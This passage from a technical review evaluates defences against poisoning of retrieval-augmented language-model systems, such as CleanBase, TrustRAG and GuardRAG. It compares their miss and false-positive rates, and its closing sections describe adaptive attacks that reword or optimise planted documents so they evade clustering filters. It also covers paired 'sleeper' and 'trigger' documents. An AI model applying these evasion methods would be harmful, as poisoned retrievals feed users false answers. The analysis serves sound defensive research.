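TrustRAG matched CleanBase's overall average attack success rate of 9% and was far better against white-box PoisonedRAG. CleanBase's results also varied widely between collections. On HotpotQA, it reduced the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 97% to 6%. On NQ, it reduced the success rate of the white-box version from 91% to only 73%, and planted documents still made up 71% of those retrieved. Adding MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions inside retrieved documents, lowered the average for white-box PoisonedRAG to only 24.7%, presumably because those documents contain no instructions to ignore.

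The documents that CleanBase misses often seem to target the same question. For black-box PoisonedRAG on NQ, it missed 48 of the 500 planted documents. If each had been the only one left for its question, the attack might have succeeded on about half of those 48 questions, judging by Zou and colleagues' results for single documents, but it succeeded on only 12. This pattern makes sense for a method that looks for cliques, because when a group has too few links between its documents, the method misses several of them together.

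CleanBase scanned FiQA, a medium-sized collection of 57,638 documents, in one minute, while PromptGuard took 13 minutes and DataSentinel took 614. At the same speed, DataSentinel would need about 20 days to scan NQ. Jin and colleagues instead tested it on a sample of 5,000 clean documents from each of the large collections. CleanBase spends most of its time finding the nearest neighbours. Jin and colleagues' released code builds the graph, prunes it and searches for cliques in separate scripts, so an operator could try a different threshold without repeating the nearest-neighbour search.

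### Which steps matter

Jin and colleagues changed one part of CleanBase at a time and measured the effect on black-box PoisonedRAG. Each cell gives the clean-document loss, followed by the miss rate:

| Version | NQ | FiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full CleanBase | 1.8% / 9.6% | 0.8% / 4.4% |
| All links kept | 99.5% / 0% | 99.7% / 0% |
| No nearest-neighbour step | Too many links to search | 25.6% / 0.4% |
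| Links only between mutual neighbours | 1.5% / 9.6% | 0.8% / 4.4% |
| Densest groups instead of cliques | 1.8% / 16.6% | 0.5% / 5.6% |
| Euclidean distance instead of cosine | 1.8% / 31.6% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| ANCE embeddings | 0.6% / 92.6% | 0.3% / 25.8% |

CleanBase separates planted from clean documents almost entirely by using a threshold to remove weaker links. Before that step, when every document is linked to its ten nearest neighbours, almost every document belongs to a trio whose members are all linked to each other, so cliques don't distinguish planted documents from clean ones.

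Random pairs of documents make a poor baseline for similarity, as results without the nearest-neighbour step show. For this version, Jin and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of similarity from random pairs and kept pairs more than six standard deviations above the mean. If the similarities followed a bell curve, about one pair in a billion would pass, or some 3,500 pairs on NQ, but 2.34 billion passed. The distribution may look roughly bell-shaped in the middle, but it contains far more very similar pairs than a bell curve would, presumably because a large collection has many pages on related subjects. On FiQA, where the search was feasible, this version flagged a quarter of the clean documents.

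Requiring mutual neighbours made no difference to black-box PoisonedRAG on these two collections, but it raised the average miss rate over all attacks and collections from 6.6% to 13.4%. With this requirement, the method missed exactly 20% of the documents from the plain-instruction attack on four collections, even though those documents are identical within each group. One possible cause is that the search program discards each document's top result, assuming it is the document itself. Among identical documents, the top result could be another member of the group, which would then lose its mutual links.

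The version that looks for dense groups maximises the average number of links per document. Larger, looser groups can score higher on that measure, so this version can miss a small planted group. Cliques suit attacks with five similar documents better, but a group no longer counts as a clique once a single link falls below the threshold. Jin and colleagues suggest approximate cliques, which tolerate a few missing links, as a possible improvement, though they would probably flag more clean documents.

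The ANCE result is the most worrying for an operator because CleanBase also flagged fewer clean documents with this encoder, so a failed scan would look like a successful scan of an almost clean collection. This may happen because ANCE's embeddings are crowded together. If linked documents had an average cosine of 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.015, the threshold would be 0.9975, and only pairs of near-identical texts would reach it. An operator could check for this by planting a few harmless test groups and seeing whether the scan finds them.

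The operator can adjust two settings to reduce either missed poisoned documents or false alarms, but reducing one increases the other. In tests on FiQA, Jin and colleagues found that raising the number of neighbours from 5 to 100 reduced misses but flagged more clean documents. Raising the threshold from one to four standard deviations above the mean had the opposite effect.

### K-means over the collection

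Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describe a filter that applies K-means to the collection before retrieval. The filter flags any document that lies too close to the centre of its cluster. If m(d) is the embedding of document d and μᵢ is the centre of its cluster, the rule is

flag d if sim(m(d), μᵢ) > τ

where sim is cosine similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One equation in the paper has the inequality the other way round, but the explanation beside it and the pseudocode both use this version. Si and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.86 and 0.90 and found little difference in the results.

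Closeness to a centre is a doubtful sign of poisoning, because it depends heavily on the size of the cluster. Suppose a cluster has N documents with embeddings of length 1, and the average cosine between two of them is s. A typical document then has a cosine with the centre of about

√(s + (1 − s)/N)

A document alone in its cluster is its own centre, so its similarity to the centre is 1 and the filter always flags it. Two clean documents with a cosine of 0.7 to each other have a cosine of 0.92 to their shared centre, which is also above the threshold. In a cluster of 1,000 documents with an average cosine of 0.3 to each other, a typical document has a cosine of 0.55 to the centre. Five planted documents would hardly move the centre of such a cluster, so they could be very close to each other but still far from the centre. To catch them, k-means would have to produce clusters about as small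 as the planted groups, and the filter would then flag many clean documents too.

SeCon-RAG therefore deletes a document only if another filter also flags it. In that filter, a language model extracts the names, purpose and relationships in each document and compares them with ten clean documents that the researchers chose by hand for each dataset. Requiring both filters to agree protects clean documents, but a planted document survives if either filter misses it. After retrieval, the language model also checks whether each document fits the question, the other documents and the model's own knowledge.

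Si and colleagues tried each filter alone, with Mistral Nemo answering. These are the attack success rates for PoisonedRAG at the highest and lowest poisoning levels they tested:

| Benchmark and poisoning level | Clustering only | Language-model filter only | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 100% | 2% | 2% | 3.6% |
| HotpotQA, 20% | 9% | 11% | 4.5% |
| NQ, 100% | 3% | 3% | 2.5% |
| NQ, 20% | 10% | 8% | 10.2% |
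| MS-MARCO, 100% | 7% | 6% | 0% |
| MS-MARCO, 20% | 12% | 8% | 9.1% |

These figures are weak evidence about clustering. The last column repeats the results for the complete system, so the check after retrieval was apparently active throughout and may have caught most of what the filters missed. The combination deletes only documents that both filters would delete, so it can't remove more planted documents than clustering alone. Yet the attack succeeded less often with the combination in four of the six rows. Keeping more clean documents may have helped the later check, or some of the differences may be noise.

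A different experiment better shows how much the filters contribute. On HotpotQA at the highest poisoning level, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with no defense, 56% without the later check, 25% without the two filters, and 8% against the complete system. The two filters together therefore stopped less than half of the attacks, and clustering may account for only part of that.

It is also unclear whether the experiments scanned whole collections. Si and colleagues report running times of 1.21 to 1.45 minutes per batch of questions. Calling a language model once for each NQ passage in that time would require more than 30,000 calls a second, so either the timing leaves out the scan or the filters ran on far fewer documents. The prompt for the language-model filter also refers to the question, which a defender wouldn't know in advance.

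A clearer test of k-means used a very small collection. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) studied a system that directs military drones and ground robots according to 60 written rules. Their attacker adds rules full of words common to all kinds of orders, such as "gate", "drone" and "perimeter", so that the retriever returns them for almost any request. A single such rule was among the three retrieved for 17 of 20 requests.

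K-means found 13 of 24 poisoned rules, and its F1 score of 0.684 implies that it wrongly flagged one clean rule. Solanki and colleagues attribute the misses to the poisoned rules lying among the legitimate ones instead of forming a separate group. They got better results from a detector that looks for rules about equally close to all three of the collection's rule categories. This sign is available only in collections with such categories.

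### Documents that keep appearing together

A defender could also search a collection by checking which documents the retriever repeatedly returns together across many questions. If an attacker's documents are meant to work together, the retriever should return them together. *Semantic Chameleon* includes an exploratory test of a method that clusters the results of many searches and flags documents that appear together unusually often.

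In that study, the attacker plants documents in pairs. One, the "sleeper", is mostly ordinary text on a subject such as access control, with a few phrases that bring its embedding close to its partner's. The other, the "trigger", contains the harmful instructions. The attacker wants the retriever to return both for a particular request and neither for ordinary ones.

The method achieved an F1 score of 0.182 on a collection of Wikipedia articles from FEVER and 0.003 on 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Even if the method had found every planted document, these scores would mean that only about one in ten flagged documents was planted on FEVER, and one in 670 on Security Stack Exchange. The comparison began with only nine attacks on each collection, so the exact scores are uncertain, but both are far too low to be useful.

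Clean documents on one subject also keep appearing together, which probably explains many of the false alarms. On Security Stack Exchange, the signal was also often missing, because the retriever returned both planted documents in only four of the nine attacks. On FEVER, the retriever returned both every time, but it also returned them for most ordinary questions.

Another method worked better, with F1 scores of 0.632 and 0.171. It compares how often the retriever returned each document for sensitive questions with how often it did so for ordinary ones. This method doesn't look for groups, and the defender must decide which questions are sensitive.

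Coordinated poisoning of a single factual question would be harder to detect with co-retrieval. The planted documents would appear together only when someone asked that question or a close variant, so the defender would need a log with many such requests. By then, some users would already have received the false answer.

Retrieval patterns reveal more about a document that serves many unrelated questions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, 2026) describes a scanner from Cisco that looks for these documents, known as hubs. In a test on a million web documents from MS-MARCO, the scanner scored hubs clearly higher than clean documents. Such a scanner could complement CleanBase, because an attacker who plants one document for many questions leaves no group for CleanBase to find. But five documents that all target one question would not look like hubs.

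### Collections that keep changing

Jin and colleagues clean a fixed collection once, before the system goes into use. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) points out that most research on poisoning uses fixed collections, while many real systems take in new documents continuously. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) notes that periodically rescanning a large collection takes a lot of computation, and that a planted document can influence answers until the next scan. Checking documents as they arrive would shorten that period, but Pathak and Sharma prove in *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) that such checks also have limits.

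CleanBase could probably handle new documents without starting again, by finding each one's nearest neighbours and comparing their similarities with the existing threshold. But a clique needs three documents, so if an attacker uploads one a week, CleanBase can't flag the first two until the third arrives. The operator would then have to delete two documents that had been in use for a week or more, and two are often enough to mislead the model.

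## Tests of how many clean documents are discarded

A defence runs on every question, or over the whole collection, while attackers target only a few questions. Most of the documents it examines are therefore clean. If the defence often discards clean documents, it can do more damage than the attack, especially when no other document contains the answer.

### Why K-means always finds something to delete

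K-means with K = 2 always returns two groups, so a rule that always deletes the denser one will delete clean documents on every question that nobody has attacked. With five retrieved documents, it will delete between one and four. If the denser group is the larger one about half the time, the rule will delete 50% of the documents on average.

Zhou and colleagues found almost exactly this when they ran TrustRAG's filter on unpoisoned retrievals without its word-overlap test. Across three benchmarks and three encoders, it kept between 47.8% and 52.6% of the clean documents. These are the shares kept with the BGE encoder:

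| Benchmark | Kept without the word-overlap test | Kept with it |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 51.4% | 87.6% |
| HotpotQA | 49.6% | 81.0% |
| MS-MARCO | 47.8% | 66.8% |

The test helps because clean passages on the same subject usually have different authors, so they rarely share much wording. On MS-MARCO, the filter still deleted a third of the clean documents, perhaps because web pages often share copied sentences.

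The test makes the filter miss more planted documents when only one of the five retrieved documents is planted. Suppose the retriever returned one planted document and four clean ones for each of 100 questions. Without the test, the filter would delete about 47 planted documents and 194 clean ones, based on the F1 score of 27.5 and the clean retention of 51.5% that Zhou and colleagues report for NQ. With the test, it would delete about two planted documents and 55 clean ones. The test would therefore save roughly 140 clean documents but let another 45 planted ones through.

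That looks like a good trade, because deleting documents at random would also remove four clean ones for every planted one.

### What the losses do to answers

How much a lost document matters depends on whether the model needed it. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy without an attack for Mistral Nemo, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| Benchmark | No retrieval | Retrieval, no defence | Clustering only | Full TrustRAG |
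|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 72% | 72% | 69% | 78% |
| HotpotQA | 53% | 77% | 73% | 79% |
| MS-MARCO | 75% | 81% | 79% | 85% |

Clustering alone lowered scores by two to four points. On NQ, however, the models did just as well with no documents, so a filter could have deleted everything without lowering the score. HotpotQA is the only one of the three benchmarks where retrieval helped much. Full TrustRAG beat the undefended system on every benchmark because its second stage adds a passage that the model writes from memory, which hides any drop in score caused by clustering.

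*CamoDocs* reports a test on NeoQA, a benchmark built on fictional content, so the answers are not in a model's training data. Llama 3.1 8B answered 29.1% of the questions correctly with retrieval and 3.3% without. With the TrustRAG defence switched on and no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved documents and accuracy fell to 5.8%, eliminating about nine-tenths of the benefit of retrieval.

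On HotpotQA, in the same set-up, TrustRAG removed only 12.8% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%. The model scored 37.2% with no documents, so TrustRAG lost 5.4 of the 11.9 points that retrieval had added.

Clustering may not cause all of this loss. *CamoDocs* also varied TrustRAG's similarity threshold from 0.10 to 0.99 on NeoQA, and accuracy never rose above 12.6%. At 0.99, the filter should delete a group only if its documents are nearly identical. The remaining loss probably comes from the language-model check, which compares documents with the model's own knowledge, because NeoQA's events are fictional and the model has no knowledge of them.

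Jin and colleagues provide a more direct measure of what filtering does to retrieval. Each question in their six collections has one or more documents marked as containing the relevant knowledge. They took up to 500 questions per collection that nobody had attacked and counted how often at least one of those documents reached the model:

| Collection | No defence | TrustRAG | CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
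| NQ | 52.2% | 39.4% | 52.2% |
| HotpotQA | 81.0% | 60.4% | 80.2% |
| FiQA | 49.4% | 48.3% | 49.4% |
| ArguAna | 55.4% | 41.4% | 55.6% |
| SciFact | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| FEVER | 72.8% | 57.6% | 71.4% |
| Average | 66.0% | 55.4% | 65.7% |

TrustRAG lost a correct document for roughly one question in ten, and CleanBase for about one in 300. This difference makes sense because TrustRAG filters the retrieved documents. Documents that answer a question resemble it, and therefore each other, so TrustRAG searches for tight groups where the useful documents are. CleanBase compares documents with the rest of the collection, where most of the closest groups are unrelated to any given question.

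The effect on the replies is harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues measured accuracy as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each reply and a reference answer. With TrustRAG, the average score fell from 74.7 to 69.0 (out of 100). But the score fell by seven points on SciFact, where TrustRAG lost no correct documents, and rose slightly on ArguAna, where it lost the correct document for a quarter of the questions that had one. The score evidently reflects the second stage's prompts at least as much as the deletions.

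Dahal and Xiong looked for a different harm, wrong answers that appear only because the defence is running. With clean retrieval, switching on TrustRAG raised the share of replies containing the attacker's chosen answer by 12 percentage points on HotpotQA and nine on NQ. These figures count every mention, including replies that reject the answer. In the experiment with one planted document per HotpotQA question, they read the 20 replies in which the false answer newly appeared after they added TrustRAG, and found that only six endorsed it. The real harm on clean questions is therefore probably well below 12 points.

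### Copies and paraphrases

Jiao and colleagues ran GuardRAG on ten retrieved documents with no attack, first unchanged, then with near-identical copies of correct passages added, and finally with paraphrases of correct passages in place of the copies.

| Retrieved documents | Near-duplicates removed per question | Documents deleted by clustering | Total clean-document loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
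| Ordinary | 0.34 | 0.80 | 11.4% | 90% |
| With copies | 2.22 | 0.50 | 27.2% | 90% |
| With paraphrases | 0.00 | 3.56 | 35.6% | 72% |

The total combines two different kinds of loss. When copies are added, most of the 27.2% is surplus copies, so the model loses no information and accuracy stays the same. Paraphrases differ too much for the duplicate check to catch but are similar enough to form a compact, relevant group, so the filter removes several correct passages together.

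On ordinary retrievals, GuardRAG's clustering deleted an average of 0.80 documents per question. Since every deleted group has at least three members, GuardRAG deleted a group for at most 27% of the questions, compared with about 90% for CoordGuard without a score limit. Jiao and colleagues didn't compare GuardRAG's 90% accuracy with an undefended run on the same clean questions, so the effect of these deletions on accuracy is unknown.

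These losses are higher than GuardRAG's losses under attack. With five planted documents per HotpotQA question, it deleted 3% of the clean documents. GuardRAG deletes only the most suspicious group of documents for each question. During an attack, that group usually consists of planted documents, but when there is no attack, it consists of clean ones. TrustRAG shows the same pattern less strongly. On NQ, it deleted 7% of the clean documents when three of the five documents were planted and 12.4% when none were. A loss rate measured during an attack therefore does not reliably predict the loss in everyday use.

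Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 did not report the false-positive rate at the setting the defence uses. Their count is strict, since the 12 include TrustRAG, whose paper reports the equivalent clean retention rate.

### The base rate

CleanBase's average clean-document loss of 1.9% sounds small, but the number of planted documents is much smaller. On NQ it wrongly flagged 1.8% of 2,681,468 clean passages, which is about 48,300. Of the 500 documents planted by black-box PoisonedRAG, it caught about 452. The share of flagged documents that were really planted is

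452 / (452 + 48,300) ≈ 0.9%

CleanBase deletes 107 clean documents for each planted one it deletes. Against the white-box attack, it caught only 137 planted documents and deleted about 350 clean ones for each. These attacks covered 100 questions at once. The ratio would be higher for an attacker targeting one question, who would plant perhaps five documents, while the number of clean deletions would hardly change.

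On SciFact, by contrast, 99% of CleanBase's deletions were correct. It caught all 500 planted documents and wrongly flagged about five of the 5,183 clean ones. This is partly because the false-positive rate was lower than on NQ, but mainly because planted documents made up nearly 9% of the collection, compared with 0.02% on NQ. For even half of its deletions on NQ to be correct, CleanBase would need a false-positive rate of about 0.017%, roughly a hundredth of its actual rate.

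Whether 107 to one is acceptable depends on the cost of each mistake. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard result from decision theory for this. Let ρ be the cost of keeping a planted document divided by the cost of deleting a clean one. An operator who wants to minimise the expected cost should delete a document if its probability p of being planted satisfies

p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

A document that CleanBase flags on NQ has a probability p of about 0.009 of being poisoned, so deleting it is worthwhile only if ρ, the harm of keeping a poisoned document relative to losing a clean one, is at least 107. Kumar and Sahaym's illustrative values of ρ run from 1 to 20. At ρ = 20, the expected loss is equivalent to about 0.19 clean documents if the operator keeps a flagged document and 0.99 if the operator deletes it, so the operator should ignore the flag.

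This rule simplifies by treating documents one at a time, although five planted documents do more harm together than any of them would alone. The value of ρ could reasonably be above 107, since a false dosage in a medical assistant could easily be worse than the loss of a hundred passages that nobody asks about. But the operator has to judge how these harms compare, because miss rates and false-positive rates don't measure them.

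### Are the deleted documents redundant?

Jin and colleagues argue that deleting a clean document does almost no harm, because large collections contain the same information in several places. Their results on ordinary questions fit this claim. CleanBase deleted 4.0% of HotpotQA's documents and 3.4% of FEVER's, but the share of questions with a correct document fell by 0.8 and 1.4 percentage points.

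As they acknowledge, however, those questions may simply not have needed the deleted documents. They therefore ran a second test. They pooled the clean documents wrongly flagged by CleanBase, PromptGuard or DataSentinel. They then drew up to 500 documents per collection and had GPT-4o-mini write a question from each. These are the averages over the collections:

| Defence | Source document retrieved | Similarity of reply to reference answer |
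|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 83.4 |
| CleanBase | 85.0% | 82.8 |
| TrustRAG | 64.1% | 74.8 |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 73.8 |

CleanBase's replies were almost as good as those of the undefended system, but few of the documents in the pool of wrongly flagged documents were ones that CleanBase had flagged. On NQ, PromptGuard wrongly flagged 35.9% of the clean documents, so those flagged by CleanBase can have made up only about 5% of the pool, or about 25 of the 500 questions. The other 475 or so questions concern documents that CleanBase never deleted, so they raise its average towards that of the undefended system.

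With CleanBase, the share of questions whose source document was retrievable fell by 8.8 points and average similarity fell by 0.6 points, or about seven points of similarity for each lost document. The same calculation for PromptGuard gives about 11 points. PromptGuard deletes so much that few alternative sources remain, so its figure is a reasonable estimate of the similarity lost when other documents can rarely replace the deleted one. By this rough estimate, other documents made up for some of CleanBase's deletions but not most of them.

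On HotpotQA, losing a document to CleanBase lowered similarity about half as much as losing one to PromptGuard (9 points against 19), and on FEVER it lowered it nearly as much (14 against 17). Similarity didn't change on NQ and rose slightly on FiQA, so these estimates are very noisy. The scale is also hard to interpret, because a reply that names the wrong county can have an embedding close to that of the correct reply.

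A more basic problem with the redundancy argument is that if five clean pages repeat one fact in similar words, they may form a clique, and CleanBase then deletes all five. Only a page that gives the same fact in quite different words would survive. Similar documents also need not be redundant. Two encyclopedia entries on neighbouring villages can be nearly identical except for the names and population figures, which may be what the user is asking for.

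A better test would use questions written only from the documents that CleanBase itself deletes. The SciFact test comes closest. Its percentages imply a pool of 23 documents, which is small because few documents were wrongly flagged. CleanBase deleted the source document for five of the 23 questions. Average similarity across all 23 fell by 1.4 points, which is again about six or seven points per deleted document.

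### Which clean documents look coordinated

Clean documents risk being discarded when they share both a subject and most of their wording. For example, dozens of newspapers may print one agency report with small changes. Successive versions of a product manual also share most of their text, as do records that staff fill in from a template, such as incident reports, property listings or clinical notes. Like planted documents, these resemble each other because they were written from one source.

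In Kumar and Sahaym's experiments, a baseline that removes only exact copies and near-duplicates deleted 15% of the clean documents retrieved from a collection of financial reports, but at most 0.5% of those from medical abstracts, legal contracts and Wikipedia. TrustRAG's clustering also did worst on the financial reports, where it deleted 67% of the clean documents. Near-duplicates can't account for all of that loss. Many of the other deleted passages were presumably tables and notes that repeat the same phrases with different figures.

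RAGDefender also did worst on the financial reports, where it deleted about 12% of the clean documents, compared with 3–6% in the other collections. That was still far less than TrustRAG deleted from the financial reports. Across all four collections, RAGDefender deleted an average of 5.7% of the clean documents and TrustRAG 24.4%. Kumar and Sahaym measured these rates with planted documents present. RAGDefender always deletes at least one document, so when none are planted it must delete at least one clean document.

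Results on the questions that Jin and colleagues generated also suggest that clean documents are discarded because their text is templated. When TrustRAG filtered the retrieved documents, the source document remained for only 31.6% of the questions on HotpotQA and on FEVER, compared with over 96% without a defence. On NQ, which also comes from Wikipedia, it remained for 71.8%. HotpotQA and FEVER consist largely of the opening paragraphs of articles, which tend to follow a pattern such as name, dates, nationality and occupation. A question about one minor footballer probably retrieves several of these paragraphs, and the filter classifies them as a coordinated group.

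These tests all used benchmark collections and benchmark or generated questions, not traffic from a deployed system. A company's help desk could have far more templated text than Wikipedia, and its users may ask mainly about the details that differ between versions. A 2% loss on NQ therefore may not be close to the loss on internal documents.

### Ways to lose fewer clean documents

Raising the minimum group size is the simplest way to discard fewer clean documents. Clean pairs are much more common than clean groups of four or five, so each increase spares many documents. But an attacker can avoid detection by planting fewer documents than the minimum, and even two are often enough to mislead the model.

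The GuardRAG experiment showed that removing duplicates first works well against copied text. Doing this before a CleanBase scan would reduce a syndicated story to one copy, which can't form a clique. But if an attacker plants identical documents, the one remaining copy can't form a clique either. Near-duplicates also aren't always interchangeable. If two versions of a manual differ only in a maximum voltage, a rule that keeps the higher-ranked one may keep the outdated figure.

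An operator could instead keep one document from every flagged group. This preserves most of the information in repeated clean text, but it doesn't help with village entries that each contain different facts. It also leaves one planted document in place after a real attack, so it makes sense mainly alongside something like TrustRAG's language-model check. None of these studies tested this option.

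Operators can limit the loss of clean documents by calibrating the filter. They run it on ordinary questions, assume that the retrieved documents are clean, and set the threshold so that the filter deletes no more than a chosen share. Kumar and Sahaym did this for three filters that score documents individually, using 20 questions from each collection. Two met their targets on average, deleting 0.3% against a target of 1% and 9.8% against a target of 10%. The third deleted 10.3% against a target of 1%. Twenty questions are evidently too few, and if an attacker has already planted documents, the calibration will treat them as normal.

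Instead of deleting flagged documents, an operator can quarantine them, withholding them from retrieval until someone reviews them, so that clean documents flagged by mistake can be restored. Kumar and Sahaym's cost model includes quarantine as a third option with its own cost per document, but their main experiments don't use it. On NQ, reviewing the roughly 48,700 flagged documents at one minute each would take over 800 hours. CleanBase flags documents in groups of at least three, so if the groups didn't overlap, checking one document per group would reduce this to at most about 16,000 documents, or about 270 hours.

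The reviewer can also use information that embeddings leave out, such as who uploaded the documents, when, and whether the same text appears on a known publisher's site. That should clear most syndicated news and templated records quickly, although the text of some groups of honest uploads can't be distinguished from an attack. Users have no access to quarantined documents until the review is finished, so urgent material would need to be reviewed first, such as a new safety notice that several departments may post in nearly the same words on the same day.

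## Tests against attackers who know the defence

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker did nothing to avoid clustering. An adaptive attack is one designed with the defence in mind. Jin and colleagues argue that clustering still helps against such an attack, because the attacker can get round it only by planting fewer documents or by making them less alike. Planting fewer gives the false answer less support, and making them less alike should make them harder to retrieve or less persuasive. Zhou and colleagues go further, arguing that only documents that closely resemble each other can mislead the model, and that TrustRAG's clustering stops those.

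The success an attacker gives up to evade the defence is the original attack's success rate with no defence minus the adapted attack's success rate against the defence. If the adapted attack does better against the defence than the original attack does, adapting was worthwhile for the attacker, however large that loss.

### What it costs to be less alike

If two planted documents' embeddings each have a cosine similarity of c to the question's embedding, and their components perpendicular to it have a cosine similarity of r, the documents have a cosine similarity of c² + (1 − c²)r. An attacker can therefore make the documents less similar by lowering either c or r.

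For five remainders of length 1, the average similarity of a pair, r̄, can't fall below −0.25, because the squared length of their sum is 5 + 20r̄ and can't be negative. The average similarity of the documents is therefore at least 0.76 with c = 0.9 and at least 0.36 with c = 0.7. The practical limit is higher because all five documents have to assert the same false answer.

But the attacker doesn't need to reach this limit. The documents only have to be about as dissimilar as clean ones, which had an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.77 in GuardRAG's experiments. Five documents with c = 0.8 and r = 0.35 would match that.

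How much an attacker loses by evading the defence therefore depends mainly on how far c can fall before the retriever ranks clean passages above the poisoned ones. The loss should be small for questions that few clean passages match well, and larger for questions that many match well. Most of the results below fit this pattern, with attackers losing more on NQ than on HotpotQA.

### Varied documents

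Zhou and colleagues had a language model write planted documents that differed in meaning, reasoning and style. They compared them with the original PoisonedRAG documents, using Mistral Nemo to answer the questions. Neither set contained a copy of the question. These are the results with five planted documents per question:

| Benchmark | Documents | Planted share of retrieved documents | Planted share after clustering | Attack success, language-model check only | Attack success, both stages |
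|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Original | 48% | 10% | 28% | 1% |
| | Varied | 29% | 22% | 12% | 8% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 99% | 1% | 28% | 4% |
| | Varied | 88% | 50% | 22% | 18% |
| MS-MARCO | Original | 36% | 7% | 12% | 4% |
| | Varied | 20% | 17% | 10% | 7% |

The full system kept attack success on NQ to 1–9% against one to five varied documents. Clustering contributed little to this result. Averaged over the three benchmarks and all five document counts, adding clustering to the language-model check lowered attack success from 19% to 5% for the original documents, but only from 10% to 9% for the varied ones.

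On NQ and MS-MARCO, this is partly because the retriever returned only one or two varied documents on average, too few to form much of a group. The defence failed more clearly on HotpotQA, where on average more than four of the five retrieved documents were planted, and half of those left after clustering were still planted.

The results only partly support the claim that varied documents can't mislead the model. With the language-model check alone, the varied documents succeeded less often than the originals on NQ, but the retriever had also returned fewer of them. On HotpotQA, where it returned most of both kinds, the varied documents succeeded 22% of the time and the originals 28%, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 questions. Against the full system, the varied documents did better on all three benchmarks, and on HotpotQA they succeeded more than four times as often. An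 attacker who expected TrustRAG would therefore choose them. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the varied documents succeed without a defence, so it is unknown how much varying the documents reduces their success.

Copying the question into the varied documents would probably help the retriever find them. It would also give them a shared string, which would show up in both their embeddings and TrustRAG's word-overlap test. In this case the attacker does face the dilemma that Zhou and colleagues describe.

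Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG against five planted documents split into groups of three and two, with different content in each group. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without a defence and 6% with GuardRAG, which removed 99% of the planted documents.

The removal rate suggests that the split into two groups mostly failed, so this result is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks. GuardRAG deletes only one group per question. If it had found two separate groups, it could have removed at most three of the five planted documents, or 60%. To reach 99% with all five retrieved, it must have merged the two groups for nearly every question. The experiment shows that GuardRAG tolerates a modest amount of variety, but it doesn't test groups that are separate, in which case at least two planted documents would remain.

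Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase against an attacker who knows the algorithm but not its settings, and who cannot access the retriever. They had GPT-4o-mini reword the planted documents to differ from each other as much as possible while keeping their meaning. CleanBase's average miss rate over six collections rose to 20.3%, compared with 5.7% for the original black-box documents in the main experiments.

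Without a defence, rewording reduced the attack's average success rate only from 52.7% to 46.8%, and planted documents still made up 95% of those retrieved. With CleanBase, rewording more than doubled the success rate, from 8.3% to 20.0%, but this was still less than half the reworded attack's rate without a defence.

Results varied widely between collections. On NQ, CleanBase missed 41% of the reworded documents, and the attack succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 12% for the original attack. Without the defence, rewording lowered the success rate only from 95% to 87%. On SciFact, CleanBase missed under 1% of the reworded documents, and rewording lowered the undefended success rate from 60% to 34%.

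In the prompt they print for this test, Jin and colleagues ask only for different versions of the question. The false statements may therefore have kept their original wording. If so, an attacker who reworded those too could do better against CleanBase.

### Attackers with full knowledge

Jiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who could run GuardRAG. For each question, this attacker wrote 15 candidate passages and used feedback from the defence to choose five that would rank well without forming a compact group. GuardRAG removed 72% of the planted documents, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time.

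Without a defence, the same documents succeeded 77% of the time, the same rate as ordinary black-box PoisonedRAG in what appears to be the same set-up, HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B. Against GuardRAG, they succeeded almost four times as often as the ordinary attack, which succeeded 6% of the time. The only visible drawback was weaker retrieval, with at least three planted documents reaching the top ten for 93% of the questions, compared with 100% in the test with two groups.

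GuardRAG still prevented most of these attacks, but only 64% of the replies contained the correct answer, compared with 88% in the test with two groups. At least 13% of the replies must have contained neither the correct answer nor the attacker's, and the attack's success rate doesn't count these failures. Choosing from 15 candidates is a fairly limited search, so a more determined attacker might well achieve a success rate above 23%.

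CleanBase did much worse against full knowledge. Jin and colleagues adapted white-box PoisonedRAG so that it pursued two goals at once, high similarity to the question and low similarity between the planted documents. The attacker knew the encoders used by the retriever and by CleanBase. The table compares this attack with the original:

| Collection | Original, no defence | Adapted, no defence | Adapted, with CleanBase | Adapted documents missed |
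|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 90% | 60% | 57% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 77% | 77% | 100% |
| FiQA | 46% | 37% | 33% | 96% |
| ArguAna | 8% | 6% | 7% | 93% |
| SciFact | 37% | 32% | 31% | 88% |
| FEVER | 17% | 20% | 19% | 100% |
| Average | 48.8% | 38.7% | 37.3% | 96.1% |

On average, evading the defence lowers the attacker's success rate from 48.8% to 37.3%, so the attacker keeps about three-quarters of the original success. Almost all of this 11.5-point drop comes from adapting the documents, and only 1.4 points come from what CleanBase then deletes.

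In Jin and colleagues' main experiments, the original white-box attack succeeded 58.3% of the time without a defence and 29.5% of the time against CleanBase. The adapted attack's 37.3% is therefore probably an improvement, though a modest one, because CleanBase already missed many of the original white-box documents. Measured from 58.3%, the drop in success would be 21 points, but the main experiments were separate runs and may have used a different answering model, so 48.8% is the fairer baseline.

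Adapting to the defence reduced attack success most on NQ, by 33 points, because planted documents fell from 97% of those retrieved to 53%. On HotpotQA, they fell only from 99% to 87%, and attack success fell by 18 points. Success on ArguAna and FEVER was low from the start, so those collections provide little evidence of how much adapting reduces success, and they pull the average reduction down.

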